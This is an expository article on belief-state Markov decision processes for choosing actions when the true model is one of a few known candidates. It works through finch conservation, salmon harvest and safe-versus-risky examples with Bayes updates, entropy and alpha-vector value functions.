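# Belief-state MDPs for control under a small set of candidate models

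## A decision problem whose rules are one of a few known candidates

Control under a small set of candidate models is the problem of choosing good actions in a system whose state is visible but whose rules are known only to be one of a few fully specified candidates. An agent, meaning any person or program that chooses actions, starts with a probability for each candidate and updates these probabilities as it sees the results of its actions. If the agent treats these probabilities as part of the state, the problem becomes a larger one with known rules, called a belief-state Markov decision process. Control engineers had this idea by the 1960s, and ecologists, medical researchers and computer scientists have since come to it under different names.

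The Gouldian finch, a threatened bird of northern Australia, is a small real example. Its wild populations suffer from unsuitable fire and grazing regimes and from introduced predators such as feral cats. *MOMDPs* (Chadès, Carwardine and colleagues, 2012) describes a population in the Kimberley region whose manager can do one of four things each year: nothing, improve the management of fire and grazing, control the cats, or put up nesting boxes. Four experts each forecast how the population would respond to each option. Experts 1 and 4 gave similar answers and favoured fire and grazing management. Expert 2 put more faith in cat control and nesting boxes. Expert 3 ranked the boxes first, believing that habitat loss and competition among the birds hold the population back, but also thought well of the other two measures. Because there is only one population, the manager cannot test each forecast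 separately and can learn only from managing the birds.

### Planning with one known model

If the manager considers only one expert's forecast, the problem is a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states s, a set of actions a, transition probabilities P(s'|s,a) for moving to state s' after taking action a in state s, and a reward r(s,a). The main assumption, called the Markov property, is that the next state and the reward depend on the present state and action, not on how the system got there. The finch problem has two states, a Low and a High chance that the population persists. Chadès and colleagues set the yearly reward at 20 in High and 0 in Low, minus 5 for any action other than doing nothing.

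A policy is a rule that picks an action from whatever the agent has observed so far. The horizon H is the number of decisions the agent will make, and it may be infinite. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count: a reward that arrives t steps from now counts for γ^t of its face value. The agent wants the policy with the largest expected value of

Σ_t γ^t r(s_t, a_t), with t running from 0 to H−1.

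Richard Bellman's dynamic programming, a method of the 1950s, finds that policy by working backwards from the end. Let V_n(s) be the most the agent can expect from state s with n decisions left, and let V_0(s) be zero. Then

V_n(s) = max_a [ r(s,a) + γ Σ_{s'} P(s'|s,a) V_{n−1}(s') ].

This is the Bellman equation. The bracket adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of the next state, and the best action maximizes this sum. With an infinite horizon and γ below 1, the same function V appears on both sides.

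Suppose the finch manager has two decisions left and does not discount. In the final year no measure can repay its cost, so V_1 is 0 in Low and 20 in High. In the year before, a measure costs 5 and reaching High is worth 20, so the measure is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of High by more than a quarter. In this invented example, all four experts give a Low population a 0.2 chance of recovering by itself. With nesting boxes, Expert 3 puts the chance at 0.8, Expert 2 at 0.6, and Experts 1 and 4 at 0.3. Doing nothing is then worth 0.2 × 20 = 4 under every forecast. Boxes are worth −5 + 0.8 × 20 = 11 under Expert 3's forecast, 7 under Expert 2's, and 1 under the other two. Nesting boxes are therefore the better choice under the models of Experts 2 and 3, but doing nothing is better under those of Experts 1 and 4.

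### Hidden states and Bayes' rule

The partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is the standard tool for decisions in which the agent cannot observe everything relevant. The state changes as in an MDP, but the agent sees only an observation o, which has probability Z(o|s',a) given the action a and the resulting state s'. A typical example is a robot that locates itself with noisy sensors. One observation rarely identifies the state, so the best action may depend on the whole history of actions and observations.

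Bayes' rule condenses that history into probabilities. The agent starts with a prior, its probability for each possibility before the evidence comes in, and ends with a posterior, its probability afterwards. For possibilities numbered m,

posterior(m) = prior(m) × Pr(evidence | m) / Σ_k prior(k) × Pr(evidence | k).

Chadès and colleagues gave each of the four experts a prior of 0.25. Suppose the manager puts up boxes and a Low population turns High. In the invented forecasts, Experts 1 to 4 gave that event probabilities of 0.3, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.3. Because the priors are equal, dividing each forecast by their sum, 2, gives posteriors of 0.15, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.15. Expert 3's probability rises the most, while those of Experts 1 and 4 fall equally because both gave the event the same probability.

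### The problem stated exactly

The agent has M fully specified candidate MDPs, numbered from 1 to M, that share the same states and actions. Candidate m has transition probabilities P_m(s'|s,a) and rewards r_m(s,a). One candidate is the true one, and the agent holds a prior b_0(m) over which it is. The agent sees the state s at every step but never sees the index m.

Chadès and colleagues spelled out four assumptions that make this a special, simpler kind of POMDP. They assume that the true model is in the set, that the agent's actions affect the state but not which candidate is true, that the true candidate stays the same throughout the problem, and that the agent sees the state without error but gets no separate signal about the index. The only hidden part of the full state (s, m) is therefore the index m, which never changes. The finch problem has 2 × 4 = 8 such pairs, and the manager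 can always rule out half of them by observing the state.

The last three assumptions make the problem easier to solve. A POMDP can handle a true model that drifts with the climate, or a bird count that misses birds, but the computation is harder. The assumption that the true model is among the candidates is more difficult to drop. Chadès and colleagues called it simplistic, though standard practice in their field, and described dropping it as an unsolved challenge.

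A policy's worth is its average over the prior:

J(π) = Σ_m b_0(m) E_m[ Σ_t γ^t r_m(s_t, a_t) ],

where E_m is the expected value when candidate m is true and the agent follows policy π. The inner expectation covers chance inside one candidate, and the outer sum covers the agent's ignorance of which candidate it faces. The policy that makes J largest is the Bayes-optimal policy. For the manager with two decisions left, equal priors put the average chance of recovery with boxes at 0.5, so boxes are worth −5 + 10 = 5 against 4 for doing nothing, and up they go.

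Over longer horizons, a policy that depends only on the visible state is not sufficient in general. According to *RL in Latent MDPs is Tractable* (2024), a hidden factor breaks the Markov property even if it never changes. A Low population in the first year and a Low population after ten years of failed nesting boxes are the same state s, but the manager should treat them differently.

This problem sits between two more familiar ones. In the first, the model is known, so the agent only has to plan. It can do this by solving the Bellman equation, in time that grows polynomially with the size of the tables, and it learns nothing new as it acts. In the second, which covers most of reinforcement learning, the agent knows the states and actions but has to estimate all the probabilities from experience. A short list of candidate models leaves much less to learn. Chadès and colleagues also built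 a version of the finch problem with 81 states, describing four interacting species, and candidate models from two experts. An agent that started from nothing would have to estimate up to 81 × 4 × 80 = 25,920 separate transition probabilities for the four actions. An agent that trusts the list only has to determine which of the two models is correct. With one observation a year of an endangered bird, only the second task is feasible.

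The candidates also differ from the "uncertain transition matrices" of much work on robust control, where the true probabilities may change at every step. If the true model is fixed, a bad year is evidence about later years. Raskin and Sankur (2014), in *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes*, objected that allowing the probabilities to change at every step is a simplification that ignores what the observed history reveals about the system, and so gives overly pessimistic results.

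### Origins

In *Dynamic Programming and Adaptive Processes* (1959), Bellman and Kalaba aimed to lay a mathematical foundation for what they called adaptive decision processes, which they found throughout statistics, operations research and the control of machines. A year later the Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum published his theory of dual control, in which a control action both directs the system and probes it, affecting how well the controller can estimate the system later. Åström (1965), in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*, then gave the general treatment of Markov processes that the controller sees only in part, the framework that operations researchers later named the POMDP. Control theorists called the probability distribution over the hidden state a hyperstate. They could write down its Bellman equation, but the hyperstate's dimension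 long kept them from solving realistic problems.

Fisheries scientists ran into the same wall. Walters and Hilborn (1975), in *Adaptive Control of Fishing Systems*, asked how many sockeye salmon to let through to spawn in Canada's Fraser River in the years between its large runs. Two curves fitted the records about equally well. On the Ricker curve, more than about two million spawners crowd each other and produce fewer young. On the Beverton–Holt curve, production only levels off. Walters and Hilborn saw that the probabilities of the rival models could join the state variables in a dynamic program, provided the true model was among them, and judged the result too large to compute. They compared four fixed plans instead. Each of the three experimental plans runs until the manager can be reasonably sure which curve is right, and then switches to the best policy for that curve. They estimated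 these discounted catches, in millions of fish:

| Fish allowed to spawn | Ricker curve true | Beverton–Holt curve true |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million indefinitely (the policy then in force) | 77.2 | 92.4 |
| 1.5 million for 15 years | 77.8 | 108.2 |
| 2.0 million for 5 years | 75.4 | 110.9 |
| 3.0 million for 3 years | 71.7 | 110.6 |

Walters and Hilborn offered a prior of 0.7 and 0.3 as an illustration. With the columns weighted this way, the 15-year plan ranks first at 86.9. The policy then in force ranks last at 81.8, and it is not the best choice under either curve. Three years later, Walters and Hilborn's *Ecological Optimization and Adaptive Management* (1978) reviewed the prospects for this kind of reasoning in ecology. Chadès and colleagues credit them with coining the term adaptive management, or learning by doing.

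### One object, several names

Chadès and colleagues called the problem a hidden-model MDP. They wanted to bring ecologists the POMDP solvers developed in robotics, because the usual method in ecology, a grid over the possible probabilities, could handle only very small problems.

In medicine, the candidate models come from different studies. Two respected calculators of cardiovascular risk, from the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association and from the Framingham Heart Study, give conflicting estimates for the same patient, and the best treatment plan depends on which calculator is used. *Multi-model Markov decision processes* (Steimle, Kaufman and Denton, 2021) introduced the name in its title for problems with several conflicting data sources. Doctors need a protocol they can follow, so much of the research in this field focuses on policies that use only the patient's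 current state, even where a policy that also uses the patient's history would do better.

Raskin and Sankur's multiple-environment MDP, which comes from research on system verification, has no prior over the candidates. The task is to find one policy that reaches a required probability of success in each environment, such as a treatment that must work for two populations of patients whom doctors cannot tell apart. Without a prior, the agent may have to randomise. In one of their small examples, only a policy that chooses at random between two actions can reach a success probability of 0.5 in both environments, whereas an agent that maximises an average over a prior never needs to randomise. Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives*, defend the worst-case aim by arguing that a good average under an arbitrary prior can hide bad performance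 in one candidate. This objection is fair when nobody can defend the prior, but weaker when the agent has good grounds for it. A worst-case policy can still learn from what it observes, but the worst-case aim ignores how likely each candidate was at the outset. Brice and colleagues also let the state itself be partly hidden, as does *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (2025).

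Reinforcement learning researchers mostly use the name latent MDP. In *RL for Latent MDPs*, Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2021) list other names for the framework, including contextual, concurrent and multi-modal MDP. In their version, the agent goes through many episodes, each governed by one of M candidates drawn at random, as when a website serves a series of users whose tastes it cannot see. The agent does not know the candidates in advance and must learn them across episodes while keeping its regret small. Regret is the total shortfall against what a planner that knew the candidates could guarantee. This task is harder than the finch manager's, and without further assumptions the number of episodes it takes can grow exponentially with M. Once the agent has learned the candidates, each new episode is a hidden-model MDP with a known candidate set.

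## Making the posterior part of the state

Adding the posterior over the experts to the visible state gives the finch manager the information from past years that the visible state alone lacks. The derivation first writes the problem as a POMDP whose state includes the index of the true candidate as a hidden component. It then replaces that component with the probabilities the agent assigns to the candidates, which the agent can always calculate.

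### From M candidates to one POMDP

Raskin (2026), in *An Introduction to Multi-Environment Markov Decision Processes*, builds the POMDP with states (s, m), where s is a visible state and m is a candidate model. With S visible states and M candidates, there are S × M pairs. Taking action a in (s, m) leads to (s', m) with probability P_m(s'|s,a), so m never changes. The agent observes only s', without error. At the start, the pair (s_0, m) has probability b_0(m), where s_0 is the visible starting state, and every other pair has probability zero. We can add rewards by letting action a in (s, m) earn r_m(s,a).

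For the eight pairs of the finch problem, each action needs a table of 8 × 8 = 64 transition probabilities, at least 48 of which are zero. The other 16 form four 2 × 2 blocks, one per expert, and the system never leaves the block it started in.

This POMDP is the original problem in different notation. The agent sees the same states and chooses among the same actions in both, so any policy for one is a policy for the other, and its expected reward in the POMDP equals the average J(π) over the prior. Any method that solves POMDPs therefore solves the candidate-set problem.

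A general POMDP method, however, keeps a probability for every pair (s, m), even though the agent always knows s. *Planning under Uncertainty for Robotic Tasks with Mixed Observability*, by Ong, Png and colleagues, describes a way to avoid this waste for robots that sense some parts of their state accurately and others poorly. Their mixed-observability MDP splits the state into a visible part and a hidden part, and keeps a belief only about the hidden part. In one example, an underwater vehicle has 100 possible horizontal positions, 5 depths and 25 orientations, or 12,500 states. If a pressure sensor and a gyroscope reveal the depth and the orientation, the planner can use beliefs with 100 entries instead of 12,500, in 125 separate sets, one for each combination of depth and orientation.

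For example, two yes-or-no variables have four joint states, so the set of all beliefs about them is a tetrahedron, with each corner representing certainty in one state. An agent that sees the first variable can only hold beliefs on two opposite edges, one for each value of that variable.

Chadès and colleagues obtained the hidden-model MDP from this framework by making the candidate index the hidden part of the state and holding it fixed. Beliefs over the eight state-model pairs in the finch problem form a seven-dimensional simplex, but the manager's beliefs always lie in one of two three-dimensional pieces of it, one for Low and one for High. The reduction is larger in the version with 81 states and two experts, where a 161-dimensional simplex shrinks to 81 line segments.

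The construction assumes that s is observed exactly, but bird counts are rarely exact. Ong and colleagues suggest treating a component as fully observed anyway if the remaining error is small for the task. The optimal value calculated this way is an upper bound on what the agent can achieve, because the plan assumes information that the agent does not fully have.

### The update

In a general POMDP with pairs as states, Bayes' rule gives the new belief after action a and observation o as

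b'(s',m') ∝ Z(o|(s',m'),a) Σ_{s,m} P((s',m')|(s,m),a) b(s,m),

where ∝ means "equal up to the constant that makes the entries sum to one". The structure of the candidate-set problem removes nearly all of this. The observation is the new state itself, so the factor Z is 1 for pairs that contain the observed s' and 0 for the rest. In the sum, only pairs that contain the current state s have positive belief, and only the term with m = m' has a positive transition probability. One term remains:

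b'(m) = b(m) P_m(s'|s,a) / Σ_k b(k) P_k(s'|s,a).

The denominator is the probability the agent assigned to s' before seeing it. If it is zero, every candidate the agent still considers possible assigned s' probability zero. In that case, *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics* (Bordais and Raskin, 2026) lets the update return an arbitrary belief. This is harmless as long as the true model is among the candidates, because the denominator is then never zero.

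The agent's own choice of action does not appear in the formula. A policy cannot see m, so after any given history it chooses a with the same probability whichever candidate is true, and that probability cancels. Applying the update repeatedly from the prior gives

b_t(m) ∝ b_0(m) × P_m(s_1|s_0,a_0) × P_m(s_2|s_1,a_1) × … × P_m(s_t|s_{t−1},a_{t−1}).

Because a product does not depend on the order of its factors, the belief depends only on how often each transition occurred.

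Rewards can be evidence as well. Kwon and colleagues treat the next state and the reward as one joint observation and multiply the likelihoods:

b'(m) ∝ b(m) P_m(s'|s,a) R_m(r|s,a),

where R_m(r|s,a) is the probability that candidate m gives to the reward r, and r_m(s,a) is its mean. (If the reward and the next state depend on each other within a candidate, their joint probability takes the place of the product.) In their version the candidates may also differ in where the process starts, so the first state already shifts the belief. Chadès and colleagues allow the candidates to have different rewards but update on the next state alone. That is correct if the manager never observes a separate reward, or if the reward follows from the state and action, as it does for the finches. An agent that does observe informative rewards would waste evidence by leaving them out.

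The short formula also takes less computation than the general one, a comparison Suilen (2020) makes in *Entropy Guided Decision Making in Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes*. The general update sums over all old states for each possible new state, so its computation grows with the square of the number of states. The short one needs one multiplication per candidate and one sum that they all share, so its computation grows linearly in M. For the 81-state finch problem, the general formula applied to the 162 pairs takes about 162², or 26,000, multiplications, while the short one takes two. Planning programs run the update at every step they simulate, so the difference adds up. Part of the saving comes from the frozen index. If the true candidate could change from year to year, each new probability would need a sum over all the previous candidates, and the computation would grow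 with M².

### An example with two candidates

In one example, an agent repeatedly chooses between a safe action and a risky one, and there is only one visible state. The safe action always gives a reward of 0.6. The risky action gives a reward of either 1 or 0, and the probability of 1 is 0.8 under model 1 and 0.2 under model 2. Because M = 2, the belief is a single number b, the probability of model 1. The prior is b = 0.6. An agent that knew the true model would always take the risky action under model 1 and the safe action under model 2.

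The visible state never changes, so all the evidence comes from rewards. The safe action pays the same under both models and leaves b where it was. The risky action pays 1 with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56 in the agent's eyes, and the two possible updates are

after a success: b' = (0.6 × 0.8) / 0.56 = 0.48 / 0.56 = 6/7,

after a failure: b' = (0.6 × 0.2) / 0.44 = 0.12 / 0.44 = 3/11.

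Odds make the pattern plainer. The prior odds for model 1 are 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5. A success is four times as likely under model 1 as under model 2, so it multiplies the odds by 4, and a failure divides them by 4. A success and a failure cancel. All that matters is the number of successes minus the number of failures:

| Successes minus failures | Belief in model 1 | Chance that the next risky action pays 1 |
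|---|---|---|
| −2 | 3/35 ≈ 0.086 | 0.251 |
| −1 | 3/11 ≈ 0.273 | 0.364 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.56 |
| +1 | 6/7 ≈ 0.857 | 0.714 |
| +2 | 24/25 = 0.96 | 0.776 |

Bordais and Raskin use a card game that works in the same way. A deck holds either two copies of card 1 and one of card 2, or the reverse, and a player draws from it before guessing which card is duplicated. With a prior of 3/4 that it is card 2, drawing card 2 raises the probability to 6/7 and drawing card 1 lowers it to 3/5. The two draws are equally strong evidence, since one doubles the odds from 3 to 6 and the other halves them to 1.5. The probability steps are unequal only because the same proportional change in odds moves a probability less when it is closer to 1. Raskin, in retelling the example, instead takes the unequal steps to mean that the evidence against card 2 being duplicated is weaker than the evidence for it.

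### Where the belief goes on average

Before acting, the agent can work out its expected next belief. Write p(s') for the denominator of the update, the agent's probability of seeing s'. Multiplying each possible new belief by its probability and adding up gives

Σ_{s'} p(s') b'(m) = Σ_{s'} b(m) P_m(s'|s,a) = b(m).

Averaging b'(m) over next states gives b(m), because the weight p(s') cancels the denominator of b'(m) and candidate m's own probabilities sum to one. A process whose expected next value equals its present value is called a martingale. In the two-action example, the expected next belief is 0.56 × 6/7 + 0.44 × 3/11 = 0.48 + 0.12 = 0.6. In the card game, the player's belief rises by 3/28 with probability 7/12 and falls by 3/20 with probability 5/12. Each product is 1/16, so the expected change is zero.

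An agent therefore cannot plan to become more confident in model 1 on average, because if it expected that increase, it should already hold the higher belief. It can plan to become more certain about which model is correct, which is the reason to experiment.

The average here uses the agent's own probabilities, which mix the candidates. It changes if we use the true model's probabilities instead. If model 1 is true, the expected belief in model 1 after one risky action is 0.8 × 6/7 + 0.2 × 3/11 ≈ 0.74. If model 2 is true, it is about 0.39. Weighting these by 0.6 and 0.4 gives 0.6 again. In general, the expected belief in the true candidate, calculated with that candidate's probabilities, never falls.

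In a single run, the belief can still move toward the wrong candidate. Suilen gives an example with two candidates and even starting odds. One action has an outcome with probability 0.3 under candidate 1 and 0.7 under candidate 2, and the other action has an outcome with probability 0.1 under candidate 1 and 0.9 under candidate 2. Over five informative outcomes, the belief in candidate 1 goes from 0.5 through 0.3, 0.045, 0.1 and 0.012 to 0.028. Suilen supposes that candidate 1 is nevertheless the true one. Under candidate 1, that sequence of outcomes has a probability of about 1 in 680, so the low belief would be due to bad luck rather than an error in the update.

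The entropy of a belief, −Σ_m b(m) log b(m), measures its uncertainty. It is zero when one candidate has all the probability and largest when all candidates are equally likely. Because entropy is concave and the expected posterior equals the current belief, observing an outcome cannot raise the expected entropy. In the example, the prior has an entropy of 0.97 bits, and the expected entropy after one risky action is 0.70 bits. A particular outcome can still raise the entropy. For example, a failure right after a first success returns the belief from 6/7 to 0.6 and raises the entropy from 0.59 to 0.97 bits.

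Suilen proved that the expected entropy stays the same if all candidates predict the same next-state distribution, and conjectured that it strictly falls if two candidates differ and the agent is not yet certain. The conjecture follows from the strict concavity of entropy, provided that the two differing candidates both have positive probability. This condition is needed because the agent learns nothing from a disagreement with a candidate it has already ruled out.

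In a general POMDP, expected entropy can rise. In Suilen's counterexample, an agent that knows its state exactly takes an action that leads, with equal chances, to two states that look alike, so its entropy rises from 0 to 1 bit. Bordais and Raskin proved that expected entropy never rises in a POMDP if and only if an agent that knows the state for certain will continue to know it, whatever it does next. A program can check this condition quickly by going through every combination of state, action and observation. They also proved that, for goals that depend on which observations occur infinitely often, any POMDP that meets the condition can be rewritten as a candidate-set problem with a prior and the same value, though the rewritten problem may be exponentially larger.

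### Corners that the belief cannot leave

The update multiplies b(m) by a likelihood, so a candidate that starts at or reaches zero probability stays there regardless of the evidence. Each corner of the belief simplex, where one candidate has all the probability, is therefore absorbing. The edges and faces between corners are also absorbing, in the sense that a belief can move from a face to one of its corners but not back into the interior.

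A belief reaches a corner in finitely many steps only if some candidate gives an observed event a probability of exactly zero. Suilen illustrates this with an agent in a maze that has three possible maps. The agent tries to move right from the first tile and stays where it is, which is impossible on the third map. It then moves up one tile, tries to move right again, and stays put, which rules out the second map and leaves only the first. If the floor is slippery, so that a move sometimes fails on any map, neither test is conclusive, and the belief can get arbitrarily close to a corner without reaching it.

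As in the slippery maze, b never becomes 0 or 1 after the risky action, because both models allow both rewards. The safe action does not change b, so b stays at 0.6 forever if the agent always takes it. Whether an agent learns therefore depends on its policy.

### Why the state and the belief are enough

It remains to show that (s, b) has the Markov property. Let h be the whole history of states and actions up to now, ending in state s, and let b be the posterior after h. For any action a, the law of total probability gives

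Pr(s'|h,a) = Σ_m Pr(m|h,a) Pr(s'|m,h,a) = Σ_m b(m) P_m(s'|s,a).

The second equality uses two facts. Choosing a tells the agent nothing further about m, since it chose a by looking at h. And once m is fixed, the system is an ordinary MDP, so only s and a matter for what comes next. The next state thus follows the belief-weighted mixture of the candidates. After s' appears, the update gives b' as a function of b, s, a and s', with nothing left to chance. The expected reward, Σ_m b(m) r_m(s,a), also depends on the history only through s and b. Two histories that end in the same s with the same b therefore offer the same future under every plan, however different they were. (If the agent also observes rewards, the pair (s', r) takes the place of s' throughout.)

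The mixture weights come from the current belief, so they change as the agent learns. Averaging the probabilities once, under the prior, would give a different MDP, in which the risky action yields a reward of 1 with probability 0.56 on every attempt and two successes in a row have probability 0.56² ≈ 0.31. In the belief-state MDP, the first success raises the probability of the second to 5/7, so two successes in a row have probability 0.56 × 5/7 = 0.4.

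Since (s, b) has the Markov property, Bellman's equation applies to it. With V_0 equal to zero,

V_n(s,b) = max_a [ Σ_m b(m) r_m(s,a) + γ Σ_{s'} ( Σ_m b(m) P_m(s'|s,a) ) V_{n−1}(s',b') ],

where b' is the updated belief after a and s'. This is the Bellman equation of the belief MDP. Its solution with H decisions left, V_H(s_0,b_0), is the largest possible J, and the maximising actions form a Bayes-optimal policy, which needs to remember nothing but s and b. At the corner where candidate m is certain, the mixtures reduce to P_m and r_m, the belief stops moving, and the equation becomes that candidate's own. The argument carries over to a continuum of models, for instance with a Dirichlet distribution (a standard distribution over lists of probabilities) for each unknown row of the transition table, though the belief is then no longer a list of M numbers.

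The equation expresses Feldbaum's dual control without a separate term for exploration. An informative action spreads the possible values of b' more widely, and V_{n−1} already accounts for what the agent can do with the better belief.

Making the belief part of the state also allows goals about the belief itself. *Cost-Bounded Active Classification Using Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2018) considers a doctor who must decide which of several diseases a patient has. Each disease is a candidate MDP that predicts how the patient will react to tests and treatments. The doctor makes a diagnosis when the belief in one disease passes a set threshold, which is above one half so that no two diseases can qualify at once. The policy maximises the probability of reaching a diagnosis within a fixed number of steps and a fixed total cost. The state includes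 the money spent so far as well as the belief, so ordinary dynamic programming can compute the policy.

The price of the construction is that b varies continuously, so a program cannot simply list the values of V_{n−1} in a table with one row per state. For the two-action example without discounting, the equation is

V_n(b) = max { 0.6 + V_{n−1}(b), q + q V_{n−1}(4b/(1+3b)) + (1−q) V_{n−1}(b/(4−3b)) }, with q = 0.2 + 0.6b.

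The first entry is for the safe action, and the second is for the risky one, including its updates after success and failure. With one decision left and b = 0.6, the safe action has the higher value, 0.6 compared with 0.56. With more decisions left, the risky action also provides information, and whether that makes up for the 0.04 difference depends on the shape of V_{n−1}.

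## The shape of the optimal value function and the value of learning

With two decisions left in the two-action example, the agent needs the value of its last decision at the beliefs 6/7 and 3/11. Over longer horizons it needs V_{n−1} at many more beliefs. The value function over a finite horizon has finitely many linear pieces, so a program can store it.

### Why every plan is a straight line

A plan here means complete instructions for the remaining decisions: an action to take now and, for each possible outcome, a plan for what is left. Kaelbling et al. (1998) draw such plans as trees that branch at every outcome. If candidate m is true, a given plan has a definite expected total reward, α(m). The agent does not know m, so with belief b it expects

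Σ_m b(m) α(m)

from the plan. The list of M numbers α(1), …, α(M) is the plan's alpha-vector. It does not depend on the belief, so the plan's expected value is linear in the belief. With two candidates its graph is a straight line over the interval from 0 to 1, and with three it is a flat plane over a triangle.

Each of the finch manager's plans has a vector with four entries, one for each candidate model. From the Low state with two decisions left, doing nothing twice has the vector (4, 4, 4, 4), and putting up boxes and then doing nothing has (1, 7, 11, 1). Boxes are the better choice when 6b(2) + 10b(3) is more than 3. With equal priors the sum is 4, so boxes are better.

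The agent chooses the plan that is best at its current belief, so the optimal value V_n(s,b) is the maximum of all these linear functions. It is therefore convex in b, which means that between any two beliefs its graph never rises above the straight line joining its values at those beliefs. This is because the plan that is best at a belief in between has a linear value function, and the optimal value at each end is at least as high as that plan's value there, so the joining line is at least as high as the optimal value in between.

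The salmon table from Walters and Hilborn's Fraser River study contains four alpha-vectors, each with one entry per curve. Keeping the old policy is worse under both curves than letting 1.5 million fish spawn for 15 years, and 3.0 million for 3 years is worse under both than 2.0 million for 5 years. A manager can therefore discard the two inferior plans without settling on a prior. Of the two plans left, the 15-year one is better if the Ricker curve has a probability above 0.53, so managers who put that probability at 0.6 and 0.9 would choose the same plan. Below 0.53, the 5-year plan is better.

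### Computing the pieces one step at a time

A program can build the alpha-vectors for n decisions from those for n−1. Suppose that for each visible state s' it has a finite set Γ_{n−1}(s') of vectors, and that V_{n−1}(s',b') is the largest value of Σ_m b'(m) α(m) over that set. In the Bellman equation of the belief MDP, this value carries the weight p(s'), which is also the denominator of the belief update, so the two cancel:

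p(s') V_{n−1}(s',b') = max_{α in Γ_{n−1}(s')} Σ_m b(m) P_m(s'|s,a) α(m).

Write α_{s'} for the vector that the agent picks at s'. Collecting the terms that belong to each candidate gives the new vector for state s and action a:

α_new(m) = r_m(s,a) + γ Σ_{s'} P_m(s'|s,a) α_{s'}(m).

The name for this step is a backup. Chadès and colleagues obtained it by simplifying the general POMDP backup, which also sums over observations and over the next values of the hidden variable. Neither sum is necessary when the observation is the next state and the true candidate never changes. Entry m of the new vector uses only candidate m's rewards and probabilities and entry m of the old vectors. The calculation is therefore ordinary policy evaluation in M separate MDPs, and the belief matters only for choosing which α_{s'} to attach to each next state. (If the agent observes informative rewards, the pair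 (s', r) again takes the place of s'.)

The backup starts from a single vector of zeros. Each new vector comes from choosing one action and, for each possible next state, one old vector, so the set stays finite. The finch problem has four actions and two visible states, so there are at most 4 vectors per state with one decision left and at most 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 with two. In *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* (1973), Smallwood and Sondik proved for POMDPs in general that, with finitely many decisions left, the optimal value is a piecewise linear, convex function of the state probabilities.

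Most of the vectors are usually unnecessary because, at every belief, some other plan is at least as good. For each vector, solvers use a linear program to search for a belief at which it beats all the others, and they remove the vector if there is none.

### Two decisions with a safe and a risky action

With one decision left in the running example, the safe action has the vector (0.6, 0.6). The risky action has the vector (0.8, 0.2), its probabilities of giving a reward of 1 under models 1 and 2. The risky action is worth 0.2 + 0.6b, which exceeds the safe action's 0.6 only if b is above 2/3.

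With two decisions left and no discounting, a plan that begins with the risky action can respond to the outcome. The plan that switches to the safe action after a failure earns 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 1.56 under model 1 and 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.72 under model 2. These are all the plans:

| Plan | Value under model 1 | Value under model 2 | Value at b = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe twice | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
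| Risky, then risky after a success and safe after a failure | 1.56 | 0.72 | 1.224 |
| Risky twice | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.12 |
| One of each, in a fixed order | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.16 |
| Risky, then safe after a success and risky after a failure | 1.44 | 0.48 | 1.056 |

Three of these plans are best somewhere, so the value function has three pieces:

V_2(b) = max { 1.2, 0.72 + 0.84b, 0.4 + 1.2b }.

Taking the safe action twice is best up to b = 4/7, the plan that responds to the outcome is best from there to 8/9, and taking the risky action twice is best above 8/9. A failure at b = 8/9 lowers the belief to exactly 2/3, the threshold for the last decision, so an agent that starts higher would take the risky action again whatever the first outcome.

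The perverse plan in the last row is easy to discard because the plan that responds sensibly beats it under both models. The plan that takes one action of each kind in a fixed order is harder to rule out. It beats the safe plan under model 1 and the responsive plan under model 2, so neither dominates it. But at b = 4/7, where those two plans both earn 1.2, the fixed order earns only 1.143, and it is not the best choice at any belief. Because of cases like this, which Kaelbling et al. also describe, comparing vectors in pairs is not enough to remove all the useless ones.

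The threshold for trying the risky action falls from 2/3 with one decision left to 4/7 with two and about 0.504 with three. At b = 0.6, the agent should therefore play safe if it has one decision left and experiment if it has more. Some simpler rules get this choice wrong. With two decisions left, experimenting earns 0.36 more than playing safe if model 1 is true and 0.48 less if model 2 is true, so its expected advantage at b = 0.6 is 0.6 × 0.36 − 0.4 × 0.48 = 0.024.

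### Infinite horizons

With an infinite horizon and a discount factor γ below 1, the optimal value V is the limit of V_n as n grows. V is convex because a limit of convex functions is convex, but it can have infinitely many linear pieces. Sondik's *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over the Infinite Horizon* (1978) identified a class of policies, called finitely transient, whose value is still piecewise linear. According to Hansen's summary of Sondik's findings in *An Improved Policy Iteration Algorithm for Partially Observable MDPs*, V sometimes has finitely many pieces, and when it does not, a function that does can approximate it as closely as desired. A program can compute such an approximation by repeating the backup until the values stop changing much. If the last backup changed the value by at most ε at every belief, the result is within γε/(1−γ) of V, by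 a bound in Hauskrecht's *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011). For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, that is 0.09.

The two-action example with γ = 0.9 is a case with infinitely many pieces. The safe action teaches the agent nothing, so if it is the best choice once, it is the best choice from then on. The agent therefore only needs to decide when to give up on the risky action. Consider the plan that gives up as soon as failures outnumber successes by one. The expected discounted number of risky attempts is 7.87 under model 1, where each gains 0.2 over the safe action, and 1.50 under model 2, where each loses 0.4. The gains and losses balance when

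b × 0.2 × 7.87 = (1 − b) × 0.4 × 1.50,

which gives b ≈ 0.276. Below this belief the agent should play safe forever. Above it, the agent should keep trying until its belief falls below 0.276, and the more confident it is at the start, the more failures that takes. A lead of one failure is enough from any belief up to 0.604, a lead of two from any belief up to 0.859, a lead of three up to 0.961, and so on without end. Each of these plans has its own line, and the pieces crowd together as b approaches 1.

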